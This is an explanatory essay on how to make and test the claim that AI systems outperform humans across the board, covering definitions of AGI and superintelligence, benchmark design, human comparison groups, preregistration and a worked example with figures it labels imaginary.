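# How to test the claim that AI systems exceed human intelligence across the board

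## What the claim says and why it is disputed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things for which people need thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or proving a theorem. The systems at the centre of the present debate are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and respond in text. During 2026 several senior figures in the AI industry said that such systems had matched human intelligence or passed it. Other researchers denied it, often while accepting the same test results. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording, since "smarter than humans" can mean at least four things:

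- A system is superhuman in one domain, a domain being a kind of ability or work that testers score separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.
- A system has human-level intelligence in general: over the range of mental tasks it does roughly as well as a person. The usual name for this is artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ.
- A system is better than most people at most tasks.
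- A system is better than all people at everything. "Superintelligence" usually means something near this, a system far above human level in virtually all domains.

These claims need different evidence. The calculator has no general intelligence. Most people have it without being the best in the world at anything, so a machine could reach human level in general without setting a record. A system could outperform most people at most tasks and still fail at some, including things that children find easy, but one such failure would disprove the claim that it outperforms all people at everything. A testable version of the across-the-board claim is that one AI system outperforms a stated group of humans in every domain on a stated list, or in a stated share of them. Depending on the group, list and share chosen, this can be a fairly modest claim or the strongest of all.

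The tasks a system must perform to count as AGI have changed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant an autonomous computer that could perform any human task, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field moved to narrower definitions that centre on cognitive tasks. A system that can do only cognitive tasks may therefore count as AGI today, though it would not have under the original definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives an early example of the broader idea. In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car.

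Arguments about all of these claims rely on test results, and four terms recur in them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking the answers. A score is a system's result under those rules, often the percentage of tasks it gets right. A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks under stated conditions; without one, a score cannot show whether a system is better or worse than people. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains and what actions it may take. The harness can greatly change a score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that one model scored 62.7% on a puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with one harness and 99.9% with another.

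### The Turing test

The oldest proposed test, the "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, shows that a machine can pass a test without settling the dispute. In the game, a machine has to convince people that it is human in typed conversation. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, so the format looked like a test of breadth. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recounts that for decades people considered passing it nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI.

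In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported a test of GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and with the model, then had to guess which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked about 50% of the time, so the model seemed more human to these judges than the real people did.

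That is a real finding about conversation, but it is weak evidence for the larger claims. Five minutes of conversation can cover only a few of the fields Turing had in mind. The outcome also depends on the judges, who may not know what to ask. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would give itself away, so a system well above human level has to hide its superiority to pass. Passing can therefore support, at most, a claim of human-level ability.

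It's also doubtful that Turing meant the game as a measure of general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Turing's 1950 paper is about whether machines can think and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

### The argument that human-level intelligence is already here

The most prominent academic case for AGI in 2026 starts from Turing but sets a stricter standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They begin with a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and require both breadth across domains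 and depth within each.

Much of the argument is about what general intelligence does not require. In the university's account of the comment, Erika Johnson lists four things the writers say are unnecessary: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working, and superintelligence. No individual human has the first two, so it would be unfair to demand them of a machine. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

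The evidence then comes in three tiers, each more demanding than the one before:

- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The writers judged that the best language models had already met the first two tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier, because hardly any human meets it either. They also deny that any single test could mark a clear boundary. We judge other people intelligent by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and the writers want machines judged the same way.

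The Nature comment's claim concerns only human-level intelligence. The comment deliberately sets aside the standard of surpassing people across the board, so anyone who cites it as support for the view that AI meets that standard has misread it.

Philosophers quickly objected. Edward Feser, whom the essay *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes at length, argued that the writers had no serious definition of intelligence and so no serious account of how to detect it. He called their tiers of evidence "a stale appeal to the Turing test", which he thinks cannot distinguish genuine intelligence from a clever simulation. In his view, the test addresses what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, not what would make it intelligent. At Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin similarly argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could handle any task done through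 a keyboard, yet nobody would think it intelligent. He counts how an answer was produced as part of the evidence. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to treat humans and machines differently here, since we know that other people produce answers in much the way we do.

These two objections are serious if the question is whether a machine really has intelligence, but they matter much less for a claim about performance. If Maudlin's look-up table designed better bridges than every engineer alive, it would outperform them whether or not we called it intelligent. The across-the-board claim is about performance, so a tester doesn't need to settle whether the table is intelligent.

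Daniel Story's reply is harder to put aside. He noticed that the comment defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, which is already anthropocentric, yet rejects the demand for tasks that involve a body as "an anthropocentric bias". The writers respond that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that this did nothing to reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter, answered that Hawking was an embodied person who formed and pursued his own goals, which makes him a poor stand-in for a language model. Conner also thought the comment was too quick to dismiss the idea that general intelligence requires setting new goals in new situations. The writers compare LLMs to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked.

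I would be wrong to read these exchanges as mere quibbling, a tester might say, because they decide what goes on the list.

The language models of early 2026 fall short of human level if the list of required abilities includes motor control and self-directed goals. If those are left out, Chen and colleagues have a fairly strong case. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds that their comment also slips from "general intelligence" to the label AGI, and concludes that the question is a bigger problem than the answer.

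### GPT-6 Astra and the statements of September 2026

OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Huang also said that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that another 400,000 processors were on their way. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make them wrong.

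The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, went looking for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Society therefore set Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. They make an odd collection:

- Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a system can originate something that its designers cannot account for;
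- psychometric tests, an employment test, and the coffee test, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee;
- newer measures such as ARC-AGI and the length of task that a system can finish alone;
- benchmarks for game playing, robotics, scientific discovery and driving;
- ten tasks from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, of which Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two.

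Few of these comparisons use results from Astra alone. The nonprofit ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 on the model and said the result did not prove AGI. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, however, the Society's table offers only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models. Other proposed dimensions were not directly evaluated on Astra. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Society raises the same difficulty about this result, because a different and more capable internal model generated the proof, and combining that model's achievements with Astra's would describe a system that nobody has built.

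OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is close to the claim about most people and most tasks. Business Standard noted that the launch materials contained no formal claim to have reached it. The published scores don't settle the matter either. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step workflows. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether an office worker would score above or below 41.4%.

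OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone probably will, and that would count against the claim "better than all people at everything" but not against the charter's "most economically valuable work".

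### From AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a larger claim in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. He said that at the start of the year AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists and "now it's mostly smarter than them". Altman was more specific than Huang because he at least said whom he was comparing AI with. But his remarks, as reported in The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), include no list of domains or measurement, and "mostly" could refer to most scientists, most subjects or most of the time.

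On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many regard it as the most famous open problem in mathematics. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) describes the proof as some 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The community that maintains Lean's mathematical library said it was fully confident in the proof after several independent checkers had accepted it. But Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered all of it, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true.

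Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a very broad conclusion from this. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argued that proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the intellectual work in nearly every other field, so a model that can help prove it must have enough raw intelligence for those fields too and lacks only specialist knowledge and context. Elon Musk said, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) observed.

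Wang's argument works only if difficulty runs along a single scale, so that whoever can do the hardest thing can do everything easier. People are not like that, and it would be surprising if machines were. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, raised this objection, writing that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car drives itself in all conditions, and no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Those are fair points about driving, but extending a result in mathematics to everything else still requires evidence from the other domains.

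It also matters who did the work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an enthusiastic account of November's results, still says that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The Riemann proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but the across-the-board claim is about the model, and it is much less clear how much of the proof the model could have done alone.

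In a post of 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to humans. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is useful for ranking models against each other, but a limit relative to humans also requires placing people on the scale, and a model's perplexity doesn't show where they fall.

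## State the claim so that it can fail

The sentence "AI is smarter than humans" is compatible with almost any test result, because if a system does badly at one task, defenders of the claim can point to another task or to a weaker group of people. Rebecca Johnson's questions about OpenAI's wording apply here too. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" also doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The paper offers a good rule for writing such claims, which is that a system can pass a definition only if it could also fail it.

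To make the claim testable, somebody has to make these choices and write them down before the test. They depend on first deciding what counts as an achievement, and the published definitions disagree about that.

### What counts as an achievement

One approach, from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is to rate a system on two dimensions. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. Above the lowest performance level, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill.

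| Level | Performance required | Example that reaches it in a narrow area |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
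| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) |

A general system is at a given level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. A general system at level 5 would be a superintelligence. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, because these systems wrote short essays at level 2 but did most other tasks, including mathematics, at level 1.

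Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that this scheme treats generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five degrees of breadth instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. The objection matters here because the across-the-board claim is largely about breadth. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, and decline to name a figure. Two people using their framework could therefore disagree about whether a system that reaches the bar on 90% of tasks qualifies.

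The standard in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", measures something that employers and governments care about. But Morris and colleagues note that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system may have to be in use before anyone can see its economic value. A law that kept a capable system out of hospitals would then keep it from meeting the standard. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI used a more precise economic criterion, tying AGI to $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but it would be better evidence about OpenAI's business than about its models.

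In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or allowing unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up better at them is the more intelligent. By this standard, a model that outscores every mathematician after reading more mathematics than anyone could in a lifetime has shown great skill, but not necessarily great intelligence.

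A fair comparison with people must control for starting knowledge. Chollet proposes tasks that assume only what humans seem to be born with: notions of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He excludes language and even arrows, because people have to learn them.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Either way, "learns new skills more efficiently than people" is a different claim from "outperforms people", and a tester should write the two down separately.

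Definitions of superintelligence are based on performance across nearly all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Wikipedia, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a still higher bar. It draws loosely on the Legg–Hutter measure, a theoretical score averaged over all computable tasks, but describes the bar in human terms. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The paper fixes the date because better tools make people more capable, which keeps raising the human bar. Without a fixed date, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the task.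 Nobody can run this comparison directly, so a tester would need a stand-in, such as what a large research field achieved in the ten years before 2010.

### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones tried a single claim against several kinds of definition. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on what the definition counted:

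- Task performance could certify the claim, provided that one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough.
- Economic substitution gave no verdict, for lack of evidence that AI had broadly replaced human labour.
- The Levels of AGI framework had put the systems it assessed at "Emerging", below the level that best fits most earlier ideas of AGI.
- A psychometric definition, which requires parity with an educated adult across a whole profile of abilities, did not certify the claim because of weaknesses such as long-term memory.
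- Skill-acquisition efficiency did not certify it either. The best entry in a 2025 competition had solved only 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

A sixth position rejects the idea of a single threshold and so yields no verdict. The performance and psychometric definitions can disagree even when both compare the system with a well-educated adult, because the first requires it to beat that adult on selected tasks and the second requires it to match that adult in every area. Specifying the human comparison group is therefore not enough to make the claim testable.

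Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, assembled the claim from arguments in circulation, and did the scoring. The performance definition, too, was a reconstruction from common formulations. Nobody has yet tested whether a second scorer would agree. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so some of the verdicts may have changed. The finding that the verdict varies with the definition is more likely to hold, because it follows largely from what the definitions require.

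### Which humans

Company definitions tend not to specify which humans AI is being compared with. Fletcher and Khan point out that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each refer to the best human at a task, a random human, or an average over all humanity.

The median adult is a lenient standard. It fits the ordinary view that most people are generally intelligent, and testers can recruit a suitable sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) suggests a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. But this standard is too weak for specialised skills. If one adult in a thousand reads Sanskrit, a system that can make out a few words beats about 99.9% of adults and still can't read Sanskrit. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system only with people who have the skill.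 For an employer deciding whether to hand over a job, working professionals are the obvious comparison group.

A strict test compares the AI system with the best person in each domain. This is what "better than all people" literally means, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition of AGI that requires surpassing "the smartest humans". But the best surgeon, translator and chess player are different people, so this standard suits a claim of superintelligence rather than human-level intelligence.

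Whether a system exceeds the best individuals is also hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues discuss requiring a system to reach the 99th percentile of their sample in every faculty, or to match the sample's best score. They warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, and that even a highly representative sample will probably miss the full range of human ability. Testing a claim about the best individuals therefore requires comparing the system with recognised champions or the best performances on record.

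### Which tasks, and what "exceed" means

A single failure would refute a claim about "all cognitive tasks", but nobody could confirm it, because nobody can list every task. A claim about "most tasks" allows for occasional blind spots, which humans have too, but it lets the claimant choose tasks that suit the system. Aguilera Briones regards this as a central weakness of the performance definition. A workable compromise is to fix a list of tasks, state the share on which the system must outperform humans, and have testers later add some tasks that the developer has not seen.

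The claim should state how large a lead counts as exceeding humans. Any lead in the average score could count, but Burnell and colleagues note that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, so a small lead may vanish on the next run. A stricter test would require a lead larger than that variation and large enough to matter in practice. On some tasks, humans can already achieve the best possible result. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful adult can always force a draw, and no machine can do better against perfect play. A claim that AI wins in every domain should exclude such tasks or count a tie with humans as enough.

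How reliably a system must succeed can change the result even more. If a system solves a task on one attempt in four, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A tester could report 25% or 94% for the same system. The higher figure is fair if something can pick out the correct answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics, but it is badly misleading if the user has to guess which of the ten answers is right.

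Averages can also hide specific failures. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but not as Virtuoso, because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

### Time, tools, money and the number of systems

Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. That suits a claim about ability, but it can produce unrealistic comparisons, such as testing accountants without spreadsheets. Alternatively, each side can work as it normally would. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which is more usefully compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Allowing people their normal tools often makes the test harder for the machine, because tools improve people's performance. But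 those tools can't include the system under test, because people could simply copy its answers.

The claim also needs limits on time and cost. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct. A system may also do better work than a professional, but not at the same price. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. A claim with a price cap therefore needs a date, because it can be false of a system now and true of the same system later.

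The strict version of the claim is about one system with the same settings in every domain. The lenient version allows a collection of systems, and there is a real case for this. Genewein and colleagues accept that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. Bostrom describes *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects, which is much the same way that human organisations work.

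Someone could bundle Stockfish, AlphaFold and a dozen other specialist programs and call the result superhuman across the board. A collection can fairly count as one system if its builders assembled it before seeing the tasks and it chooses which part handles each task without human help. The limits on time and cost should then apply to the whole collection.

### What would refute the claim

According to Morris and colleagues, showing that a system is not AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. A claim about every domain on a list can be refuted in a similar way, but the counterexample should be a loss over a whole domain rather than one silly answer to a trick question. If the claim covers only nine domains in ten, it still holds when the system loses one domain out of ten, but fails when it loses two. The claim also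 needs a rule for results that are too close to call, or both sides will count them in their favor.

The person who applies these rules should preferably have nothing to gain from the result. Aguilera Briones describes a case in which OpenAI and Microsoft made commercial rights depend on the arrival of AGI. Under their 2019 partnership, according to public reports, OpenAI would make the initial decision about whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, and their remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. They did not say why, but letting one interested party declare that a threshold has been met is an obvious source of trouble.

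### A worked example

Take the loose claim "System X is smarter than humans." X is imaginary, and so are all the figures below. A tester could begin to make the claim precise by fixing these terms:

- X is one fixed version with the same settings throughout.
- There are five domains with 40 unpublished tasks each, and scores run from 0 to 100.
- Each side gets one attempt of up to 30 minutes per task and may use a web browser. The people may not use AI, and X may spend at most $50 on computing per task.
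- A lead of five points or more is a win for X, and a deficit of five points or more is a loss. Anything closer is undecided, because X's scores vary by nearly that much between runs.
- The claim is confirmed if X wins every domain and refuted if it loses any. Otherwise it is undecided.

Three versions of the claim then differ only in the reference population:

- **Adult version:** X outperforms the median adult in all five domains.
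- **Professional version:** X outperforms the median professional in all five domains. For the unfamiliar board game, these are professional players of other board games.
- **Specialist version:** X outperforms the best available specialist in all five domains.

| Domain | System X | Median adult | Median professional | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88 | 12 | 61 | 85 |
| Software repair | 81 | 9 | 70 | 94 |
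| Contract drafting | 77 | 35 | 71 | 93 |
| Negotiation | 66 | 50 | 60 | 88 |
| Unfamiliar board game | 58 | 49 | 57 | 90 |

The results confirm the adult version, since X's smallest lead is nine points. They refute the specialist version, because X loses four domains and is too close to call in mathematics. The professional version is undecided because X wins four domains but leads by only one point in the board game. If the tester had required wins in only four of the five domains, the same scores would have confirmed the professional version, so the tester has to write down the required share of domains before the results arrive.

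The loose claim is consistent with every result in the table. A supporter can accurately cite X's score of 88 in mathematics, which was higher than the best specialist's, and a sceptic can just as accurately cite its 32-point deficit in the board game.

### If "intelligence" has no agreed meaning

Some critics would say that making the claim precise doesn't solve the problem, because any list of domains reflects somebody's values, and a person with different values can reject the verdict without making a mistake. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent people dispute without end because the terms both describe and evaluate. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" has several features of such concepts, so we shouldn't expect more test results alone to end the argument about AGI. Chollet observes that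 ideas of intelligence vary between cultures, and that people tend not to call something intelligent if it is too unlike themselves.

A stated claim can be tested even if people disagree about what the word "intelligence" means. They can still agree on whether an AI system outscored the median adult in five named domains. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, a useful idea that experts could break down into abilities in different ways. Those experts could still agree on who ran a marathon faster. Chollet offers his own definition as one that researchers can use, not as the "one true" definition.

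The objection does limit what a tester can claim. Confirming the adult version shows only that X beat the median adult in those five domains under those conditions. Concluding that "X is smarter than humans" requires a further argument that these domains and these people are the ones that matter. Someone who thinks the list should have included comforting a frightened child can accept the scores, then write and test a rival claim that includes that domain.

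## Choose the domains before the results are known

Against professionals, the imaginary System X won four domains and led by only one point in the unfamiliar board game, which left the claim undecided. If the tester could choose the domains after seeing these results, a supporter could argue for dropping the board game, on the reasonable-sounding ground that nobody hires people to play games they have never seen. The remaining scores would then confirm the claim. A critic could refute the claim, also without changing any existing scores, by adding a sixth domain that X is known to be bad at.

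Choosing domains after seeing the results is more misleading when there are more domains to choose from. Suppose a system is exactly as good as people in 20 domains, so chance alone decides who scores higher in each. If a claimant names eight domains in advance, the system wins all eight in about one test in 256. If she picks them after seeing the results, she can find eight wins in about 87% of tests. A critic can find eight losses just as often, and in about 74% of tests the same results contain both eight wins and eight losses.

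Clinical trials have the same problem. A trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and one of them will often look good by luck. Medical researchers address this with preregistration, which means publishing what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect any data. They can still look at other outcomes later, but readers can tell which ones they had planned to report.

### What to register

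For a test of the across-the-board claim, the document should contain at least:

- **Domains.** Each needs a definition that settles what falls inside it, since "mathematics" could mean school arithmetic or open research problems.
- **Items, or the rule that generates them.** Publishing private questions would spoil them, but the tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file of questions that changes if anyone edits the file. Or the tester can publish a rule, such as "the last 40 contracts that these five firms completed before 1 March".
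- **Weights.** If the verdict uses a total, the document states how much each domain counts.
- **Exclusions.** These cover the domains left out, with reasons, and the grounds for striking an item later. A wrong answer key is a good ground, provided that whoever strikes the item doesn't know which side it hurt.
- **A stopping rule.** This fixes the number of items and runs, the versions of the system to be tested and the closing date. Without one, a developer can enter every new release and announce the one that wins. An evenly matched system that enters five times comes out ahead at least once in about 97% of cases.

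Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set rules for test tasks that would supply much of this document's content. They want each task to target a particular ability and stay private, and an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. Tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. They should vary in format, because quirks of format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

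Registration stops people from changing the list to suit the results, but it doesn't ensure that the list is good. A claimant could register five domains where she already expects the AI to win. The list therefore needs some basis other than the tester's preferences, and researchers have tried at least four.

### Lists from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have sorted mental abilities for more than a century, largely with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of this work, divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some degree.

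Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted the theory for machines. To count as AGI in their sense, a system must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. They divide thinking into ten domains and give each a tenth of the total score. Their results for two OpenAI models, in points out of ten, were:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
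|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored close to perfect on what schools teach and zero on storing new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website gives scores for only these two models, not for the models behind the claims of late 2026.

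Even with equal weights, the total score depends on how the psychologists divided abilities into domains. Three of the ten domains cover memory. If a tester merged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65%.

The score also stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't measure how far a system exceeds that level. It can support a claim of human-level ability, but showing that a system exceeds people requires a scale that extends beyond human performance.

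Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately specify a large collection of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess these tasks by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time, which keeps the definition from becoming outdated as models improve. But two assessors may use different questions, and one who wants a particular verdict can look for questions that produce it. A tester who adopts these domains should still register the questions beforehand.

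### Lists from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues drew on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning, holding back an impulse and switching to a new approach. The list also includes problem solving and social cognition, which each require several of the basic faculties to work together.

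In their protocol, the tester runs the system on a broad set of tasks for every faculty, gives the same tasks to a large sample of people, and then works out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile. Because the profile compares the system with a human sample, it can show that the system is ahead of most people, which the CHC-based score can't.

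The two lists divide mental abilities differently, which can change whether AI or humans come out ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues treat theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, as one of five abilities within on-the-spot reasoning. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition a separate faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as a full domain. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it for every faculty. A fast system that misreads people would probably look better on the Hendrycks list.

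DeepMind's list also includes faculties that lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues say that useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but that there are large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen them in training. To fill the gaps, Google and the data-science platform Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes in spring 2026 for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

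One result was Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games that won a prize for executive functions. Its co-designer describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* (zxsimon). In the farm games, a player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, the model Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote that it must finish what it had started, and kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and in some versions the pattern later reverses.

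All five people who tried the Turn Bench games found them quite trivial. That is suggestive, but five people are too few to show how a model ranks among humans. zxsimon also concedes that the games don't closely match real work or show that a model's results hold up when the prompt changes. Turn Bench could serve as a test of executive functions, but a tester would have to validate it first.

A registration should list any domain that lacks a good test as "untested". Leaving it out would narrow a claim about ten faculties to the five or six that are easy to measure. If the claim requires a win in all ten, nobody can confirm it yet, but a clear loss in any one could already refute it.

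### Lists from occupations

Testing a claim about work requires a list of the work people do. Survey researchers draw a random sample from a sampling frame, which is a list of the whole population. A register of occupations can serve as the frame. For example, O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, breaks occupations down into tasks.

The tester would draw occupations at random, draw tasks within each, and then ask people in those jobs for a real example of each task. They should provide the most recent example they completed, because if they can choose freely, they may pick their most interesting case or one they think a machine would get wrong.

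A system's total score can depend heavily on how the domains are weighted. Suppose an economy has 90 cashiers who earn $30,000 each and 10 surgeons who earn $300,000 each. Surgery counts for 10% of the test if jobs are weighted by number of workers, but about 53% if they are weighted by total pay. Either choice is defensible, and a system that is good at one job and bad at the other would get very different totals.

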